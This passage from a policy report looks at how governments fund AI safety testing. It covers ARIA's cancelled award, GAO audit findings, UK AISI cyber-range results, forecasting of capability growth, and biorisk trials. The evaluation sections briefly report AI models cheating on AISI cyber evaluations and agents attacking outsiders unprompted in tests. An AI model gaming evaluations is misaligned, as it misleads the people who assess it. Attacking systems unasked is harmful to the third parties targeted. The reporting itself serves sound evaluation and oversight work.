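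ARIA never made the £18 million award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and models had also exceeded expectations in METR's evaluations. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably select no team.

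Even so, the director had intended to complete the selection. ARIA had put in writing its right to fund nobody, but it had not occurred to him that the agency could abandon the selection so close to the application deadline until its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" An official in a more cautious department might never have had that conversation.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million went to tooling instead. She gives another reason for the new direction. The programme had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but a timely agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI agents write software that comes with a mathematical proof that it works as intended.

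ARIA also dropped the planned £8.4 million second phase of applications. ARIA said on its website that progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

ARIA spent about £1 million at most on the first stage, and stopping saved it from spending £18 million on something its director expected to be redundant. This is good evidence for keeping the right to stop, but weaker evidence for small first contracts, because ARIA acted on measurements of AI progress rather than a review of what the teams had produced, and could have learned the same thing by waiting.

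The episode also shows that different parts of a programme can depend on the same forecast. ARIA had divided its money among several areas and many teams, but faster progress undermined the plans for both machine learning and applications. ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and changed what it was buying. A finance ministry would want to know whether the money could have done more good elsewhere, such as at AISI.

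ARIA's newer call, for cyber security, has a better way of checking results. The call offers £20 million and expects to fund three to six teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The teams build software in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a separate team with its own budget of £2 million to £3 million attacks every system and reports what it finds, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Reviewers can therefore judge how working software withstands attack, rather than a plan. ARIA considers applications every quarter and may make no awards, pause the call or close it early.

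### What GAO found about federal AI purchases

In April 2026, GAO published its study of how American agencies buy AI. Its auditors examined 13 purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so they don't represent federal buying as a whole.

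Most of these agencies were buying AI to use, such as chatbots and software that assesses storm damage, rather than tests of frontier models. But an institute buying tests is likely to face the same six obstacles that officials at all five agencies reported.

| Obstacle | An example from GAO | What it implies for buying tests |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experts | Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing suppliers | Each stage needs reviewers who could otherwise be testing models |
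| Rights to data and designs | The disaster agency FEMA could not share results with states because it had not obtained the right | The first contract should let the government change a test or give it to another supplier |
| Slow purchasing | Some contracts take two years to award | One contract with options is better than a new contract for each stage |
| Vague requirements | The Pentagon's Maven programme could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries | Officials need criteria before the first stage, even if they revise them later |
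| Difficulty of testing | NIST officials said no well-defined universal AI tests existed | Buyers have no agreed standard for judging a new test |
| Unclear prices | One proposal would have cost the Army over $500 million a year in licence fees | The price should cover running, securing and replacing a test |

Maven, which uses AI to flag possible military targets in images for people to assess, came closest to a staged purchase. Its officials tried out several companies' products under fairly small contracts before committing to larger ones, and had software delivered in 90-day cycles. The programme started without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted results quickly, and officials later added more precise requirements to each new contract. Maven's experience supports starting small when nobody can yet write a good specification, but it also shows that suppliers are hard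 to hold to account without one.

To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract, but then found that it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. An AI institute that used an existing contract to move quickly could likewise find that it had no right to ask for a harder version of a test when new models came out.

Stopping a purchase is also less useful if nobody records why. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers because the improvement did not justify the extra cost. Officials did not record what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect such lessons systematically, and they agreed.

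GAO says it is too soon to tell which ways of buying AI will succeed in which circumstances, and it does not conclude that small first contracts work best.

### What staging cannot solve

Buying in stages reduces the cost of a wrong guess, but only for questions that a short first stage can answer. Three months of work may show whether a test separates strong models from weak ones, but it will not show whether the danger being tested for will matter in 2029. A government therefore still faces deep uncertainty when it decides which kinds of test to fund first.

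Reviews also take up specialists' time. If three specialists each spent five days on each of the twelve first-stage results, they would use 180 working days. At the invented cost of £150,000 per specialist per year, that comes to about £123,000, which is small next to £12 million. But an institute may have only a few specialists who understand the subject, and they can't test a new model while they are reviewing.

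Buying in stages causes delay. ARIA opened the first call for its machine learning work in April 2025, and the main project would have started at the beginning of 2026, nine months later. A government that needs a test before the next model comes out may do better to give one competent team the whole job immediately, even if that team has a fair chance of failing.

Suppliers bear some of the cost too. For the £18 million award, ARIA asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages, at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere, plans for a new non-profit organisation and, ideally, letters from people willing to work there. Teams in the first stage had ARIA's money to help with this work, but the competition was also open to teams that had to pay for it themselves. ARIA then cancelled the award. A large company can absorb the money lost on a proposal more easily than a small research group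 can, so repeated cancellations could drive away the specialists a government most wants to attract. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for proposals and letting existing projects finish, as ARIA did with its applications teams.

Cancelling one part can also leave a gap in the others. ARIA had expected the machine learning organisation to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in 2027. In her revised plan, Ammann lists future maintenance of the tools as one of the programme's open questions.

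Buying in stages works poorly for things that are no use until they are complete. A government can buy a third of its planned tests and see how well they work, but a secure building has to be finished before anyone can safely handle secret information about weapons in it. Hiring staff who need security clearances is nearly as hard to do in stages, because a first stage as short as ARIA's could end before the clearances came through.

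Renting space in an existing defence laboratory would avoid some of this commitment, if the laboratory had room. Otherwise, a government could pay for the facility and a core team outright, as general capacity, and buy individual tests in stages. It would still have to choose the facility's size before knowing how many tests it would need to run there.

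## Forecasting which tests will be needed: cyber evaluation in the UK

The number of tests a government has to build depends partly on how quickly models outgrow the old ones. AISI has tried to measure this for hacking. In November 2025, a month after the government planned to keep the institute's budget flat until 2030, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

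### How AISI measures the trend

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which researchers call the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. That horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

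The February estimate does not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software engineering.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasting. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long but could not measure it.

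AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, but the limit means that AISI understates what a well-funded attacker could do. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes both the best models' scores and how fast they appear to improve. The doubling time therefore depends partly on how much evaluators spend.

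### From halfway to finished

Short cyber tasks test one skill at a time. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that by April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. A real attacker has to combine many such skills, so AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

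According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Because evaluators count partial progress, AISI could see models improving before any of them finished all 32 steps.

| Reported | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
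| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 11 completed runs |
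| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April Mythos Preview could not finish it, but a month later a newer version of the same model could. An evaluation result can therefore become outdated before the developer announces a new model.

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. It then built a series of harder ranges, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI foresaw the problem but misjudged how long it had. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in tests that AISI ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched about two months earlier, also solved it, so a model capable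 of solving the range was already available before AISI first used it.

AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

The success rate on the range rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. A doubling time describes steady growth in task length, but results on any single test can jump this sharply between two models.

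AISI still does not know how these models would do against people defending a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The simulated network was also small, used no cloud services and had one of Windows' main password protections switched off, Help Net Security reported. AISI plans a new version in which models start either outside the network or already inside it, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The new version will correct the router fault and show whether models can get in by themselves, but AISI would have to add defenders to test whether models can evade a security team.

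### A rule for lead times

The doubling time gives planners a rough rule for how hard to make a new test. If the test takes L months to build and the task length that models can handle doubles every d months, its tasks need to be at least 2^(L/d) times as long as the tasks models can handle today, or models will catch up before the test is ready.

| Months to build the test | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
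|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 times harder | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 24 | 8 | 34 | 64 |

If the best models can manage an attack today that would take an expert 20 hours, a cyber range that takes a year to build should require about 57 hours of expert work if that time doubles every eight months, 117 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 160 if it doubles every four. If a planner assumed eight months and the doubling time turned out to be four, models would be able to complete the 57-hour range after six months, when it was only half built.

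These figures are minimums, because a test that models match on its first day is of little use for measuring later models. If a range takes five months to build and has to stay useful for another year, the planner should allow for 17 months of progress. The range then has to be about 4, 12 or 19 times harder than what today's models can handle.

The rule assumes that the doubling time stays the same while the test is being built, but AISI's estimate of it fell by about two-fifths in three months. The rule also assumes that the planner knows what models can do today. If a token limit makes models appear half as capable as they are, they will reach the test's difficulty one doubling time earlier than the planner expects.

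Another assumption is that hours of human work measure difficulty for a machine. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. The hours also can't always be measured. Diario TI reported that AISI planted no route through the Zero Energy network and that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete one, so there was no known solution on which to time an expert. AISI made Zero Energy harder by securing it better, not by adding steps, so multiplying the hours of The Last Ones would not have produced its design.

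The rule is more useful for showing the effect of delay than for setting a precise level of difficulty. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the build time from twelve months to five reduces the required difficulty from 8 times to 2.4 times. Reusable software and a team that has built ranges before could therefore help more than a more accurate forecast.

Planners also have a reason to err on the side of harder tests. A range that is too hard becomes useful as models improve, whereas one that is too easy for the best models stays too easy. If a range is three doublings too hard, every model scores zero at first, but the range becomes useful after a year if the doubling time is four months, or after two years if it is eight. In the defence planners' terms, the regret from building too hard a test shrinks with time, unless the government needs results immediately.

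An easy range still has one use, which is testing open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and try to remove their safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its figures can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps, but the NCSC also expects them to reach this level during 2027. Keeping Zero Energy would let AISI recognise when such an attack no longer requires access to a company's restricted model.

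### A formal model of testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe mathematically how testing can fall behind. They place all dangers on one scale and use these quantities:

- *y* is a level of danger, from 0 to 10 in their illustrations.
- *y_t* is the true danger of the best AI system at time *t*, which testers can't observe directly.
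- *r(y)* is test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger around level *y*.
- *ŷ* is the testers' estimate, which is the highest level of danger that any test has detected.
- *y\** is the threshold at which a government wants to act.

They assume that a test never detects a danger that isn't there, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level. Barnett and Thiergart made the same point without the mathematics.

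The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from *y* to *y_t*.

This is the chance that all the tests between *y* and the true level miss. If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of missing a danger that has risen *x* units past the threshold is e^(−kx). For a danger two units past the threshold, that chance is 37% with a sensitivity of 0.5 and about 2% with a sensitivity of 2. On average, the estimate settles about 1/*k* below the true level, which is two units for the weaker tests and half a unit for the stronger ones.

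The table applies the same formula to three ways of spreading tests across the scale. The threshold is 5, and the true danger eventually reaches 10. Sensitivity is 0.1 where testing is sparse.

| Where the tests are | Chance of never noticing, strong tests (*k* = 2) | Weak tests (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole scale | Below 0.01% | 8% |
| Mostly below 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Mostly above 6 | 0.03% | 12% |

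Placing most tests above 6 looks almost as good as testing everywhere, because testers nearly always notice the danger eventually. But they learn very little before then. When the true danger reaches the threshold of 5, their average estimate is about 1. A minister would see almost no sign of danger and then, soon afterwards, evidence of very severe danger.

Placing most tests below 6 has the opposite fault, because testers follow the early rise well but lose track just after the threshold. They also use their past estimates to choose where to test next, and since those estimates were too low, each error makes the next one more likely. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated current ability, which show the trend, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can be.

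They add that waiting raises the cost, because a government that starts late has to achieve the same sensitivity in less time, with fewer past results to help it decide what to test.

Bova and colleagues doubt that their assumptions hold in practice. After looking at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, they found it hard to work out how sensitive real tests are. A finance ministry therefore can't use the formula to decide how to divide £10 million. The formula does show why a test budget that looks sensible when AI ability is near today's level can fail later.

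### The formal model and the cyber results

A single scale of danger fits the British ranges fairly well. Models finished The Last Ones first, then Cooling Tower, then Zero Energy. The scale fits the results from Irregular, the security-testing company, less well. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests come in four grades, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates.

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
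|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but a planner who used the difficulty grades to predict which abilities would come first would have been wrong in some cases.

The assumption that tests give no false alarms is less well supported. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may pass without the skill the test was meant to measure. The router fault in Zero Energy was a different kind of error, because it gave models a head start but they still showed real skill. Both kinds of error can make a score overstate the ability being tested, so evaluators have to read what a model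 did before treating its score as a lower bound.

The warning about relying on past estimates has held up best. AISI based its forecasts on earlier results, revised them when they proved too low, and was still surprised. This is only weak evidence for the formal model, because many simpler accounts of forecasting would also predict it.

AISI came close to following the advice to balance tests. It had short tasks near current ability, The Last Ones for longer attacks, and a series of harder ranges. In November, however, it lacked a range beyond Zero Energy that the Astra models could not solve. Irregular's tests include an elite grade that serves this purpose. The grade can't show how close GPT-6 Astra is to solving an elite challenge, but it leaves room to measure the next model.

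### How expert forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, compared expert forecasts in biology with a test result that came soon after. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. Both groups estimated the yearly chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000.

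The median expert put that chance at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about when a model would pass. One or two years without an epidemic is too short a period to test their estimate that the risk would then be five times higher. The median expert also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and tightening safeguards on models could bring the risk from 1.5% back down to 0.4%. A ministry that believed the risk estimates but not the dates would have had a good case for paying for those defences first.

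The institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reported their forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can check these forecasts for years, but the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

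Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, when more results were in.

At 65% of the expected pace, something due in 12 months takes about 18. A government that followed *AI 2027* would have had some tests ready half a year early, whereas one that followed the biology experts would have been years late. The two groups were predicting different things, so this doesn't show that bold forecasters are generally better. But having a test ready five years late defeats its purpose, which is worse than losing some staff time by preparing it six months early.

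### High scores and laboratory work

A correct forecast of test scores can still mislead a funder about the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

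The main measure was how many people completed the core series of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) did, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. High scores on written biology tests had not led to a clear advantage in the laboratory.

In the trial, so few people in either group succeeded that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those four differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate.

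AISI's own results suggest more of a benefit. Non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI checked the plans in a laboratory. The two findings are compatible, because a novice may have a good plan and still lack the practical skill to carry it out. AISI's result is useful evidence on whether AI helps with planning, but a government worried about what an untrained person can make should give more weight to the trial.

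The trial tested the models available in summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A funder could repeat it with newer models. That would cost far more than another written test, because dozens of people would have to spend weeks in a laboratory, but it would measure something much closer to the harm.

The same problem arises in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber tests. Similar scores don't establish how dangerous either model is, because both could be dangerous or the tests could be a poor guide to real attacks. The gap between test performance and real harm is probably smaller in hacking than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out a computer attack itself, without relying on a person's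 manual skill.

### What a forecast can settle in a budget

The cyber trend is good reason to expect models to handle longer attacks next year. Every method AISI tried showed the length increasing, though at different rates. A government can therefore budget for replacing tests as well as building the first one.

If a range takes five months to build and stays useful for four, AISI needs to start a new one every four months and will have two under construction for one month in every four. If a range stays useful for only two months, AISI will need two or three under construction at any time. An official can predict that one small team would fall behind without knowing which model will solve the current range.

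Waiting for models to make progress on the current range before building the next one would not have worked well either. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, got halfway through The Last Ones on average, and Mythos Preview finished it in April. If AISI had started its next range when a model reached the halfway point, it would have had about two months to do five months' work. It would do better to start the next range as soon as the current one is ready.

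The same trend is a poor guide to which danger comes next. It measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete when asked, and it did not indicate that agents would attack outsiders unprompted, as they did in AISI's own tests in July. AISI also cannot use it to predict progress in biology, where the Virology Capabilities Test and the laboratory trial gave very different impressions of similar models.

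AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular level of ability, or how test results will carry over to defended systems. A finance ministry should therefore be suspicious of a bid that depends on a danger arriving in a particular year, such as 2028. It can ask whether the team would still be worth funding if the danger came two years earlier or later, and how long restarting the work would take if cutting it proved to be a mistake.
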